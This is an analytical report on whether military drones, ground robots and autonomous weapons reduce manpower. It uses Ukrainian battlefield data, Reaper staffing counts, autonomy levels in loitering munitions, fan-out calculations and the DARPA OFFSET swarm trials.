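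The corps is the original source for all these accounts. It published video of the robot at work, but that can't prove that no soldier came near the position for six weeks. Servicing the robot every 48 hours also means about 22 interruptions. If the robot drove back each time, the position was empty unless something else covered it. If soldiers went out to the robot, they still had to cross the kill zone.

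The corps has not said in any of these reports how many operators the robot needed, so this is a rough estimate. Watching a post around the clock takes three operators in eight-hour shifts, or perhaps five with days off, plus a mechanic. Keeping three infantry at the post takes nine soldiers if two-thirds are resting or training at any time. On those assumptions the robot saved about three people, and fewer if a drone crew had to watch over it. It also did a narrower job than infantry would have, because a machine gun can drive attackers back but can't search a cellar or go after men who have slipped past.

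### One surrender, announced twice

On July 9, 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade, which belongs to the same corps, announced that machines alone had captured a Russian position in Kharkiv Oblast. Infantry had already tried to storm it twice. The brigade's operators describe the attack in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. An FPV drone and a ground robot carrying three antitank mines hit the entrance to a dugout. When a second robot approached, two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. A pilot then used a small reconnaissance drone to lead them to the Ukrainian lines.

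The brigade's video shows the explosion and the sign, which is good evidence that the two men surrendered. Kottasová and colleagues point out that the brigade's claim that this had never happened before is harder to check. Only the fight took place without infantry. A team was waiting to clear the area and took over the tree line in 15 minutes once the Russians had given up. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* (2025) confirms that Ukrainian troops then controlled the fortifications.

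The operation therefore involved at least an FPV pilot, robot operators, a reconnaissance pilot and the infantry who moved in, though the accounts give no total. Army Recognition puts a typical Ukrainian assault group at 5 to 9 infantry, 4 to 6 drone operators and 1 to 3 UGV operators. If this group was similar, 10 to 18 people took part, and the robots mainly spared the infantry from having to approach an occupied dugout.

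On April 13, 2026, Zelensky said that unmanned platforms had taken an enemy position by themselves for the first time in the war, and that the Russians there had surrendered. He did not specify the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* suggested it was an assault north of Kharkiv by the Khartiia brigade, which had used 50 aerial drones as well as ground robots, but the Wall Street Journal's account of that assault mentioned no surrender. Two days after the announcement, the 3rd Assault Brigade said it had carried out the operation in the summer of 2025, according to the AFP report in TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*.

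The two announcements are almost certainly about the same two prisoners. Experts interviewed for The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) considered the president's statement mainly a PR move. The attack wasn't the first by robots alone, since ISW had reported one near Lyptsi in December 2024, according to Antena 3's *Roboți ucraineni trag cu mitraliere grele asupra militarilor ruși*.

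### More robots in each assault

NC13 told AFP in April 2026 that it had carried out more than 100 robot attacks, and that large ones used five or six explosive robots together with others carrying guns. Some Russians mistook the machines for an infantry assault and abandoned their positions. The unit estimates that ground robots spared it from sending about 2,300 soldiers into combat over 164 operations, according to a CNN report that Haqqin's *Роботы меняют войну в Украине* summarizes. That is about 14 soldiers per operation, more than the infantry in a typical assault group. These soldiers stayed out of danger, but the army presumably still needed most of them.

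The largest reported robot assault apparently failed. Russian channels claimed that 28 robots attacked near Lyman in late October 2026 and that Russian drones destroyed them all. By their account, 18 robots carried two grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. As of November 6 the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack, and Defence24 notes that it was unclear whether infantry took part. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) accepts that the Russian drones won but expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. If each robot had its own operator, the attack would have occupied at least 28 people, several times the infantry in an ordinary assault group.

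### A third of the infantry

The Third Army Corps, which is well equipped, wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026. This goal does not apply to the whole army. Reuters reported it in September without giving a starting figure or the number of soldiers replaced so far, so progress can't be measured directly.

The indirect evidence suggests that the corps had replaced far less than a third of its fighting infantry by then. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and Bidochko puts combat at only 2 percent. The corps might come close to its target if it also counts soldiers who carried supplies and stretchers among those replaced.

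The corps' commander, Andrii Biletskyi, told Reuters that infantry now performs 10 percent of the tasks it did before the constant threat from the air. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, doubts that ground robots can hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. The two views are compatible, because holding ground may depend on the remaining tenth. The deputy commander of NC13 said that robots can't clear a building or trench as an infantry team can. Biletskyi's figure also measures tasks rather than people, and soldiers who fly drones or drive robots now do many of the tasks that riflemen used to do.

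Operation Vivaldi, which the corps completed in October 2026, gives Tollast's doubt some support. The corps used robots to fire grenade launchers at Russian positions, then blew the robots up inside the fortifications. Heavy drones carried some of the robots behind Russian lines. But according to Meduza, it was small assault groups of soldiers that infiltrated the Russian defense and advanced.

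## How many people stand behind a remote strike?

The large drones the United States flies over distant countries need far more people than a ground robot or an FPV drone, although their pilots may sit on another continent. Published counts of the people needed to keep one Predator or Reaper overhead around the clock range from about 170 to just over 200. Ukraine's drone crews are small, and the force they belong to claims many more hits per person than the rest of the army. Remote strikes have killed leaders and wrecked equipment, but they have rarely taken territory on their own.

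### One aircraft, around the clock

The Reaper is a drone that watches the ground and carries missiles and bombs. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Congress' audit office, a crew of two operates it. A pilot flies the aircraft and a sensor operator controls its cameras. One crew, at a base near the target area, handles takeoff and landing. In between, a second crew in the United States controls the aircraft by satellite link.

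The Air Force plans its staffing around the combat air patrol, meaning one aircraft kept in the air day and night, including transit to and from its target area. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) reports that each Predator or Reaper patrol had 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators. GAO's *Air Force* says the service made that ratio its minimum in November 2015.

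Each seat has ten people partly because it must be filled for all 168 hours of the week. At 40 hours each, that requires 4.2 people before anyone takes leave or falls ill. With ten, each person averages about 17 hours a week at the controls. Norton explains that the ratio also has to allow for days off, administrative duties and professional education.

Aircrew are a small share of the people behind a remote strike. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the people behind a 24-hour patrol, and the table totals its entries by job.

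| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Pilots (10 for the mission, 4 for takeoff and landing) | 14 |
| Sensor operators (10 and 4) | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Video analysts | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| **Total** | **212** |

Pilots and sensor operators make up 13 percent of these people. Maintenance staff are more than a third, partly because it takes four aircraft to keep one on patrol. The Guardian gives no source for its numbers, but they fit Norton's for the aircrew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives a lower total of about 170. Aircraft that collect more images create more work for analysts. For the Global Hawk, a larger unarmed drone, the article reports an Air Force spokesman's figure of about 260 people, some 160 of whom analyze images.

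Some counts are much narrower. *Air Force Criticized for Mismanaging Drone Program* (2014) reports that the Air Force thought it needed up to 1,650 drone pilots and support personnel for 65 patrols. That is only about 25 per patrol, so the count must leave out most of the mechanics and analysts.

Before takeoff, planners find a launch site and ground control stations, intelligence staff brief the crew on the area and its armed groups, and forecasters decide whether the aircraft can fly, according to Air Combat Command's *Piecing the puzzle together*. More than 30 military specialties contribute to a patrol. The command uses this to correct the myth that Reapers fly themselves.

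### The same job with a pilot on board

Norton notes that an AC-130H gunship carries 14 crew members and a JSTARS radar aircraft between 21 and 34, so the 20 aircrew of a Reaper patrol don't look excessive. Those aircraft also spend much less time in the air than the Reaper. The Air Force would need 140 crew members to staff a gunship for continuous cover at the Reaper's ratio. But a single-seat A-10 attack aircraft, staffed the same way, would need only 10 pilots, half the aircrew of the Reaper.

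Ground staff matter more than aircrew in such comparisons. *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (Congressional Budget Office, 2021) puts 1,290 military personnel behind a notional squadron of 12 A-10s and 1,260 behind one of 12 F-16s. Without administrative overhead, which the Reaper counts probably leave out too, the A-10 squadron has 790 people, or about 66 per aircraft.

The number of A-10s needed to replace a Reaper patrol depends on how often each one flies. If each flight gives four hours over the target and every aircraft flies once a day, continuous cover would take six A-10s and about 395 people, roughly twice as many people as the Reaper patrol. If every aircraft flew twice a day, three A-10s and about 198 people would be enough, so the Reaper would save almost no manpower.

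This estimate favors the A-10 in some ways, because it leaves out the tanker crews who might have to refuel the aircraft and counts no video analysts, while the Reaper patrol has 30. But an A-10 carries far more firepower. The Reaper probably saves labor when the task is to watch one place all day, though perhaps by half rather than by a factor of ten.

### Fewer deployments, more patrols

The Reaper is better at keeping people out of danger. Most of its aircrew stay in the United States, so the Air Force also avoids the rotations that can triple the size of a force abroad.

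Some of that saving disappeared when the crews wore out. GAO reports that the units had operated at surge levels constantly since 2007. In January 2017 the Air Force approved periods away from combat for training and leave, much as if the units had been deployed, and it planned a new wing to provide the extra people. By September 2019 it had authorized 1,652 active-duty pilot positions for these aircraft and filled 1,320 of them. If it still flew about 60 patrols, as it had in 2015, that was 27 or 28 authorized positions per patrol. Some of these pilots train new ones or work on staffs instead of flying missions.

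Commanders also asked for more patrols as they became available. The Air Force flew 33 in 2008 and 60 in 2015. At 170 people each, 60 patrols would have required about 10,200 people. So even if each patrol took fewer people than equivalent cover by crewed aircraft, the number of people working on remote patrols grew, and many of those patrols might never have been flown with crewed aircraft.

Norton recommends using civilian government employees for launches, landings and transit flights. This would save money and free uniformed personnel for other work, but it wouldn't reduce the number of people needed to fly the aircraft.

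### A Ukrainian drone crew

An FPV crew usually has two to four people. One flies the drone. Another navigates, or flies a second drone that watches the target or relays the signal, and a sapper fits the explosive and detonator. A fourth may drive and stand guard. Heavy bomber drones need similar crews, who reload them and change their batteries between flights. Workshops, supply drivers, reconnaissance crews and a command post support these crews.

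Most Ukrainian units have their own drone crews. In *About 60% of damage on front line is caused by drones*, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says that each line battalion has a drone company and each brigade has a drone battalion. Бондаренко (2026) reports in the Ukrainian magazine Focus that in October 2026 the Ground Forces presented these units as a single system, the Drone Forces, that runs from battalion to corps.

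Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army assigned 293 people and 560 drones a day to Ukrainian supply routes. At Shumlianskyi's pace of one launch every 10 to 15 minutes, an operator would use 32 to 48 drones in an eight-hour shift, so 12 to 18 shifts would use all 560. This suggests that much of the work is not flying. The other people presumably searched for targets, prepared and carried drones, repaired equipment or rested, and the operators must have spent many hours waiting for something to attack.

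### Hits per person

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces are a separate branch of the military and include only some of its drone troops. Interfax-Ukraine's *USF units destroy over 100,000 Russian servicemen in year* (2026) reports a tally published by their commander, Robert Brovdi, for the 358 days to June 4, 2026. He claimed 1.65 million missions, 350,000 targets destroyed or hit, and 100,082 Russian soldiers killed or wounded, all verified in the army's Delta system.

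*USF took out more than 350,000 enemy targets* (2026) cites a BBC estimate that the branch makes up 2 percent of the armed forces and is responsible for a third of all targets destroyed. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* (2026) gives estimates of 2.5 percent of personnel and 35 percent of hits. The table combines these shares with Brovdi's tally and an assumed total of 900,000 people in Ukraine's armed forces.

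| | Unmanned Systems Forces | Rest of the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18,000–22,500 | about 880,000 |
| Targets hit in a year | 350,000 | 650,000–700,000 |
| Targets per person | 16–19 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Soldiers killed or wounded per person | 4.4–5.6 | about 0.2 |

The last row applies Brovdi's claim that his branch accounted for a third of Russian casualties. By these numbers, a member of the Unmanned Systems Forces hits 21 to 25 times as many targets as someone in the rest of the military. A different total for the armed forces would change the hits per person but not that ratio, which depends only on the branch's shares of personnel and hits.

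The ratio is a poor measure of how drones compare with other weapons, because many of the remaining 880,000 people also work with drones. Syrskyi attributes about 60 percent of the damage at the front to drones and 40 percent to artillery. Brovdi told The Telegraph that drones hit 85 percent of battlefield targets, according to LB.ua's *Мадяр* (2026). Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports an even higher claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister. If the Unmanned Systems Forces make about a third of all hits, other drone units make roughly between a quarter and three-fifths. A fair comparison would need the total numbers of drone troops and artillery troops, which neither Syrskyi nor Brovdi gave in these statements.

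The rest of the armed forces includes infantry, medics, cooks, instructors and air defense crews, most of whom are never assigned to hit targets. Some of them, such as the infantry who spot targets, make the drone crews' hits possible. The branch may also have better pilots and more drones than an ordinary brigade. Syrskyi says the branch's share of the damage rose from 4 to 33 percent after its units were grouped under one command in the summer of 2025, but part of that rise may come from moving successful units into the group.

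Brovdi's targets vary widely in value. They include 817 tanks, but also 29,903 reconnaissance drones and 7,633 long-range attack drones and decoys, about 11 percent of the 350,000 total. The categories he lists add up to roughly 183,000, so nearly half of the total falls under what he calls other junk. The count of soldiers is more informative, but it combines the dead with the wounded and comes from the side that benefits from a high number.

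The branch flew 4.7 missions for every target it hit and 16 or 17 for every Russian soldier it killed or wounded, though some of those missions must have been reconnaissance. It flew only about one mission per person every four or five days, which again implies that most of its people do something other than fly.

Even with these corrections, drone crews probably hit more targets per person than the infantry and much of the artillery they work beside. If so, drones substitute for some manpower, but only in the task of striking. This has not let either army shrink its drone force, and Brovdi planned to hit 650,000 targets the following year, up from 350,000, rather than hit the same number with fewer people.

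*Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (Terajima, 2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia's drone force had 101,000 people in April 2026, and a plan to reach 165,500 by the end of the year. *In 2026, Russia plans to double the number of unmanned systems troops* gives the goal for 2030 as more than 200,000. *рф сосредоточила на территории Украины более 721 тыс. солдат* (УНН, 2026) puts the Russian force fighting in Ukraine at 721,300. If all 101,000 drone troops were in Ukraine, they would make up 14 percent of that force.

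That makes the Russian branch about five times the size of the Ukrainian one. The gap in drone crews at the front is probably much smaller, because the Ukrainian figure excludes the drone companies and battalions inside ordinary brigades, and the Russian figure may include people in training or stationed elsewhere. All the Russian numbers come from Ukraine's military, which has reason to emphasize the threat.

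### Strikes with nobody on the ground

Ukraine's drone crews fight alongside soldiers who hold a front line, but the United States has often used aircraft and missiles where it had no ground troops. Strikes alone have sometimes achieved limited goals, and the Congressional Budget Office describes the results of such campaigns as mixed. Supporters cite Japan's surrender after the nuclear attacks of 1945 and the 1999 air war to force Serbia out of Kosovo. Skeptics cite the bombing of North Vietnam between 1969 and 1973 and the 1998 cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan.

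Ground troops make air attacks more effective because they force the enemy to choose between two dangers. Fighters who scatter and stay hidden are hard to hit from the air, but they can't easily stop an advancing army. If they gather to stop it, or move to avoid being surrounded, aircraft can find them. If no army is advancing, they can stay scattered, and an armed group that already governs a town can usually keep governing it.

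An over-the-horizon campaign, in which the attacker strikes from bases or ships outside the country, also makes targets harder to find. The Congressional Budget Office writes that information about targets, rather than the number of aircraft, has generally limited modern US air operations. Drones and intercepted communications supply part of that information. Informants and local forces provide names, confirm who lives in a house and check who died after a strike. An attacker who leaves the country loses many of those contacts.

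Drones also need more people when they are based farther from their targets. Norton says Air Force drones often fly for more than 20 hours. If a flight lasts 20 hours, a drone based two hours away has 16 hours over its target, so continuous cover takes 1.5 flights a day. A drone based six hours away has only eight hours over its target, so the same cover takes three flights a day. The longer distance therefore doubles the flying and much of the work of pilots and mechanics.

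The United States faced this problem in Afghanistan after August 2021, when it had no base there or in any neighboring country. On August 29, while American troops were still at Kabul airport, a US drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had watched the driver, an aid worker, on video for about eight hours without learning who he was, and believed he was preparing an attack for the Islamic State. It admitted the mistake in September.

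On July 31, 2022, a CIA drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, on the balcony of a house in Kabul. US officials said that no Americans were on the ground in the city and that intelligence agencies had spent months confirming who lived in the house. The strike achieved its purpose, but the Taliban, who had been sheltering him, still controlled Kabul and nearly all of the country.

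A much larger campaign in Yemen produced a similar result. From March 15 to May 6, 2025, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets belonging to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital and much of the country's Red Sea coast. At its height the campaign involved two aircraft carriers, each with roughly 5,000 people aboard. The strikes may have won a limited concession, since the Houthis agreed to stop attacking American ships. But no ground offensive followed, and the Houthis kept the capital and their main port and sank two cargo ships in July.

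In Somalia, territory did change hands. The United States withdrew most of its roughly 700 troops by January 2021 but kept striking al-Shabaab, an Islamist group allied with al-Qaeda, from outside the country. American trainers made short visits to the Somali units they worked with. In May 2022 President Biden approved the return of several hundred troops. Later that year the Somali army and clan militias, with American and Turkish air support, drove al-Shabaab out of many towns in central Somalia. In 2025 the group retook several of them as those local forces gave way, even though the United States had sharply increased its air strikes.

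## How much do fielded weapons do without an operator?

Many of the people behind a drone strike are needed because the drone requires constant attention. Software has begun to take over parts of the operator's job, mainly steering a weapon to the target area and guiding it through the last seconds of an attack. A person still picks the target for most drones in use. This partial autonomy makes each drone more likely to hit, which saves some labor, but it rarely lets one person run many drones at once.

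### Six steps of a strike

A strike consists of six steps, and software can take over any of them separately.

- **Navigation:** getting the weapon to the right area.
- **Search:** looking over the area for anything that might be a target.
- **Recognition:** working out what an object is, such as a tank or a tractor.
- **Choice of target:** picking one object to attack.
- **Decision to attack:** judging whether the attack should go ahead, given the orders, the law and who else is nearby.
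- **Final approach:** steering into the target, which may be moving.

The table shows who or what usually performs each step. "Preset" means that people settle the matter before launch.

| Weapon | Navigation | Search | Recognition | Choice | Decision | Final approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
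| Switchblade, Harop | Machine | Person | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
| Lancet | Machine | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person or machine |
| Shahed-type drone | Machine | Preset | Preset | Preset | Preset | Machine |
| Harpy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities need no pilot, though they are quite simple. Soldiers enter the coordinates of a building or power station, and the drone flies there. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number launched in October 2025 at about 5,300. No air force could have flown that many by hand. But a drone that only flies to coordinates is useless against moving targets. Russia has fitted some drones with cameras and radio links to chase such targets, but these need operators.

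### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe autonomy by the operator's place in a "loop" of finding and attacking targets. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only targets the person has approved. With a person *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but the person watches it and can stop it. With the person *out* of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can intervene.

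Only the last arrangement frees the operator entirely. A supervisor on the loop has to stay at the console even when there is nothing to do, and understand the system well enough to stop it in time. That is difficult with automatic air defenses, which are meant for attacks too fast for people to respond to. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the American Patriot system was involved in a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

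American policy doesn't use these phrases. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that "human in the loop" never appears in it. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator controls the selection.

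The Department of Defense directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could exercise before launch. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or uncrewed vehicles against incoming weapons and other equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

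It is hard to tell how many American weapons count as autonomous under this policy. Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss which systems had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a new version of the policy by September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. CSIS wants the revision to cover the software that assigns targets to weapons as well as the weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, because different groups already use the same terms to mean different things.

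### Weapons that circle and dive

A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, carries out the whole attack without an operator. Soldiers launch it from a truck toward an area where they expect enemy air defenses. It detects radar signals, compares them with a stored list and flies into a radar whose signal matches.

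The Harpy could do this decades before modern AI because radars broadcast a distinctive signal, unlike almost anything else on a battlefield. A crew can make its radar much harder for the weapon to find by switching it off. Under the American definitions, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon because its users choose a type of target rather than a particular radar, and the Department of Defense specifies that choosing a type of target doesn't count as an operator's selection.

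Israel Aerospace Industries later built the Harop, which also has a camera and a link to an operator. The operator can find and choose targets that emit nothing, and can call off the dive. The newer weapon involves people more than the older one did because an operator gives the customer a much wider choice of targets and a chance to avoid mistakes. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020.

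The American Switchblade is a small drone that soldiers launch from a tube. Its operator watches the video as it flies toward an area. Once the operator marks a target, the drone tracks it and dives, though the operator can call off the attack until shortly before impact. Russia's Lancet works similarly, but a separate reconnaissance drone usually finds the target, so a single strike can occupy two crews.

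The Lancet's maker, ZALA, has advertised versions that recognize targets automatically. Videos published since 2023 show a box locking onto a vehicle before impact, which is reasonable evidence of automatic tracking but doesn't show whether the software or the operator picked the vehicle. The videos are also a poor guide to how often the software works, because Russia publishes more of its hits than its misses.

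Another Russian drone, the V2U, may do more without an operator. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the drone could search for and select targets with an onboard computer. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous, but also writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". Both statements can be true, because CSIS's standard for end-to-end autonomy requires a drone to take a goal from its user, plan a route, navigate without GPS, identify a target and decide how to strike it. The Harpy meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but falls far short of that standard.

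### The last few hundred meters

FPV drones often lose their radio link just before impact, because hills and trees block the signal near the ground and many targets carry jammers. Terminal guidance is meant to keep the drone heading for its target when this happens. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on camera, then marks it. A small computer on the drone tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the center.

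Tracking a target does not require the computer to identify it, so it is much easier than automatic recognition. Tracking can fail if smoke or a tree hides the target, or if the tracker drifts onto a similar patch of ground. Many Ukrainian drones also have software that marks likely vehicles on the pilot's screen. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, but the crew still decides whether to attack.

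The most widely quoted hit rates come from an earlier CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, published in March 2025. She estimated that autonomous navigation toward the target raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which would cut the drones needed per hit from 5–10 to fewer than two. These are estimates, not results from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Units that get the new equipment first may also have better pilots. And guidance can't help a drone that crashes on the way or whose explosive fails to detonate.

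Even a smaller improvement would save a lot of labor. By Shumlianskyi's figures, an operator makes 0.8 to 2.4 hits an hour. At the same pace of launches, a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent would raise that to between 2.8 and 4.8. If targets kept appearing at the same rate, an army could hit as many of them with perhaps half the crews, even with each pilot still flying only one drone at a time.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

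The best-known report of a weapon attacking people by itself comes from a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. In March 2021 the panel wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" in 2020 while pursuing the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge.

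The panel said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Several news outlets then reported that an autonomous drone might have killed people for the first time. But the panel had not attributed any particular death to a Kargu-2 acting on its own, or explained how it knew which mode the drones were in. STM, the manufacturer, said an operator had to press a button before the drone could attack.

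Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not whether an operator chose its target. The report is therefore good evidence that armies were using weapons advertised as autonomous by 2020, but weak evidence that those weapons attacked without an operator. It provides even less evidence about labor, because it doesn't give the number of people who carried, launched and watched the drones.

### Why only some autonomy saves labor

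*Fan-out* is the number of machines one operator can run at once. Robotics researchers estimate it from *interaction time*, which is how long a machine needs the operator's attention before it can work alone again, and *neglect time*, which is how long it then works usefully without attention.

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds of attention and then runs alone for 90. The fan-out is (90 + 30) / 30, or four. The operator spends 30 seconds on each of the four drones and returns to the first after two minutes, when it needs attention again.

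The next table applies the formula to a 12-minute attack flight, using invented times to show how much the result depends on which steps the software takes over.

| What the software does | Operator's attention | Drone alone | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 min | 0 | 1 |
| Final approach, 15 seconds | 11 min 45 s | 15 s | 1.02 |
| Navigation and final approach | 3 min | 9 min | 4 |
| Everything except a 20-second approval | 20 s | 11 min 40 s | 36 |

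Terminal guidance barely increases the number of weapons one operator can control because it covers only the end of the flight. Automatic navigation increases it much more. Software that can search for and recognize targets increases it the most, because those tasks otherwise keep the operator looking at the screen, but they are also the tasks where a mistake can kill the wrong people.

The formula assumes that no two drones need the operator at the same time. If the times instead vary randomly around the same averages of 30 and 90 seconds, a standard queueing calculation shows that each of the four drones waits about 31 seconds on average each time it needs the operator, in addition to the 30 seconds of attention. The four together then do the work of about 3.2 drones that never had to wait. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers more than 800 meters during that wait. In combat,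 requests also tend to come together, because one ambush can put several drones in trouble at once.

An operator may therefore have to adjust how much the machines do alone as the situation changes. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) ask how many robots a team should have, how autonomous they should be, and when that autonomy should change.

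Fan-out also leaves out everyone except the operator. If four drones in the air each need a pilot, a sensor operator, a technician and a commander, they take 16 people. Software that lets one pilot fly all four reduces the total to 13. Fan-out has quadrupled, but the number of people has fallen by only 19 percent. To save much more, the army would also have to combine or automate the other jobs.

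### One commander and a hundred robots

The strongest evidence for a high fan-out (many robots per operator) comes from OFFSET, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program used field exercises and simulations to test whether swarms of small robots could help troops in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Over the program, their team had about 200 ground and aerial robots available, which cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. Some missions also included simulated robots.

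The swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the training town. The commander gave the robots tactics, such as surveying a building or forming a cordon, rather than steering them. A central program then assigned each tactic to nearby robots with suitable cameras or other equipment, and the robots planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play, according to engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024).

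Adams and colleagues recorded the commanders' mental effort, speech, hearing and physical activity, and estimated how much they had to look at. An algorithm combined these measurements into an overall workload score and classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 usable estimates as overload. The researchers also write that the scores crossed the overload threshold frequently, so the commanders seem to have had many short peaks rather than long periods of strain. The commanders still completed their missions, and the researchers answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title.

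The result is convincing about supervision, but the exercise made several other tasks easier. Printed tags that the robots' cameras could read stood in for enemies, civilians, bombs and clues, so a robot didn't have to tell a fighter from a resident, which is the hardest part of recognition in a real city. It disabled an enemy by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with a tag. The robots did, however, lose contact whenever buildings blocked the radio network. The study covered only two commanders, both trained members of the team that built the system, and ordinary soldiers might do worse.

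The ratio of one to a hundred also excludes the people in the field. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles in an OFFSET team, though it may not be the team that ratio comes from. The commander follows the mission without directly controlling the swarm, and an operator turns the plan into tactics. A "swarm health engineer" watches the network and deals with faulty robots. A field operations officer directs the support personnel who deploy and maintain the machines. Someone also has to write and test the mission plans beforehand.

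Changing batteries alone could require a sizable crew. Suppose an army wanted to keep 100 small drones in the air, each drone flew for 20 minutes on a charge, and one person took two minutes to change a battery. Five drones would land every minute, so ten people would be needed just to change batteries. Adding an operator, an engineer, an officer and three mechanics would bring the crew to 16, or about six drones per person. That is still far better than any Ukrainian FPV unit achieves, but far below the ratio of 100 drones per operator.

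### Ratios in combat

Armies in Ukraine still assign a pilot to each FPV drone in the air. CSIS estimates that one FPV strike takes three to six people, counting the commander who approves it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the drones there are mostly remotely controlled and do not cooperate with one another. He defines a swarm as a group of drones that coordinates its own movements and responds as a group, so a large number of drones is not necessarily a swarm.

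A few units have nevertheless used small groups of cooperating drones in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. The unit usually flew one reconnaissance drone with two others that dropped small bombs. Soldiers set the target area and authorized the attack, and the drones calculated when each would drop its bomb. The unit said the operation took three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine.

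On those figures, the software reduced the crew by two-thirds, from three people per drone to one. That saves much more labor than terminal guidance does for a single pilot, and the unit had achieved it with only three drones. But the figure comes from the unit itself and probably leaves out workshop staff and supply drivers. Other users had flown as many as eight drones together, a fraction of the number at Fort Campbell.

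Higher ratios of weapons to operators are already possible when people choose the targets before launch. One crew can launch a series of Shahed-type drones without flying any of them, and a Harpy crew can do the same against radars. Soldiers hiding in a tree line are much harder to target this way because they don't broadcast a signal, they move, and they can look like nearby civilians or friendly troops. Armies therefore still use a person to find them and decide whether to attack.

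## Have programs for mass drone fleets cut the number of troops?

If drones replace soldiers, an army that buys them in bulk should eventually plan for fewer people. Since 2023 the United States has started two large programs to buy cheap drones, but it is asking for a larger military in 2027 than it had when the first one began. This is only weak evidence that drones don't replace soldiers, because the drones arrived late and in small numbers, and most are ammunition for soldiers already serving.

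### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to buy drones cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that led the work, said the goal was "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the deadline was 18 to 24 months after the announcement.

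Hicks said she wanted to overcome China's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces," according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). She wasn't trying to shrink the American military, and officials said the drones would supplement expensive ships and aircraft rather than replace them.

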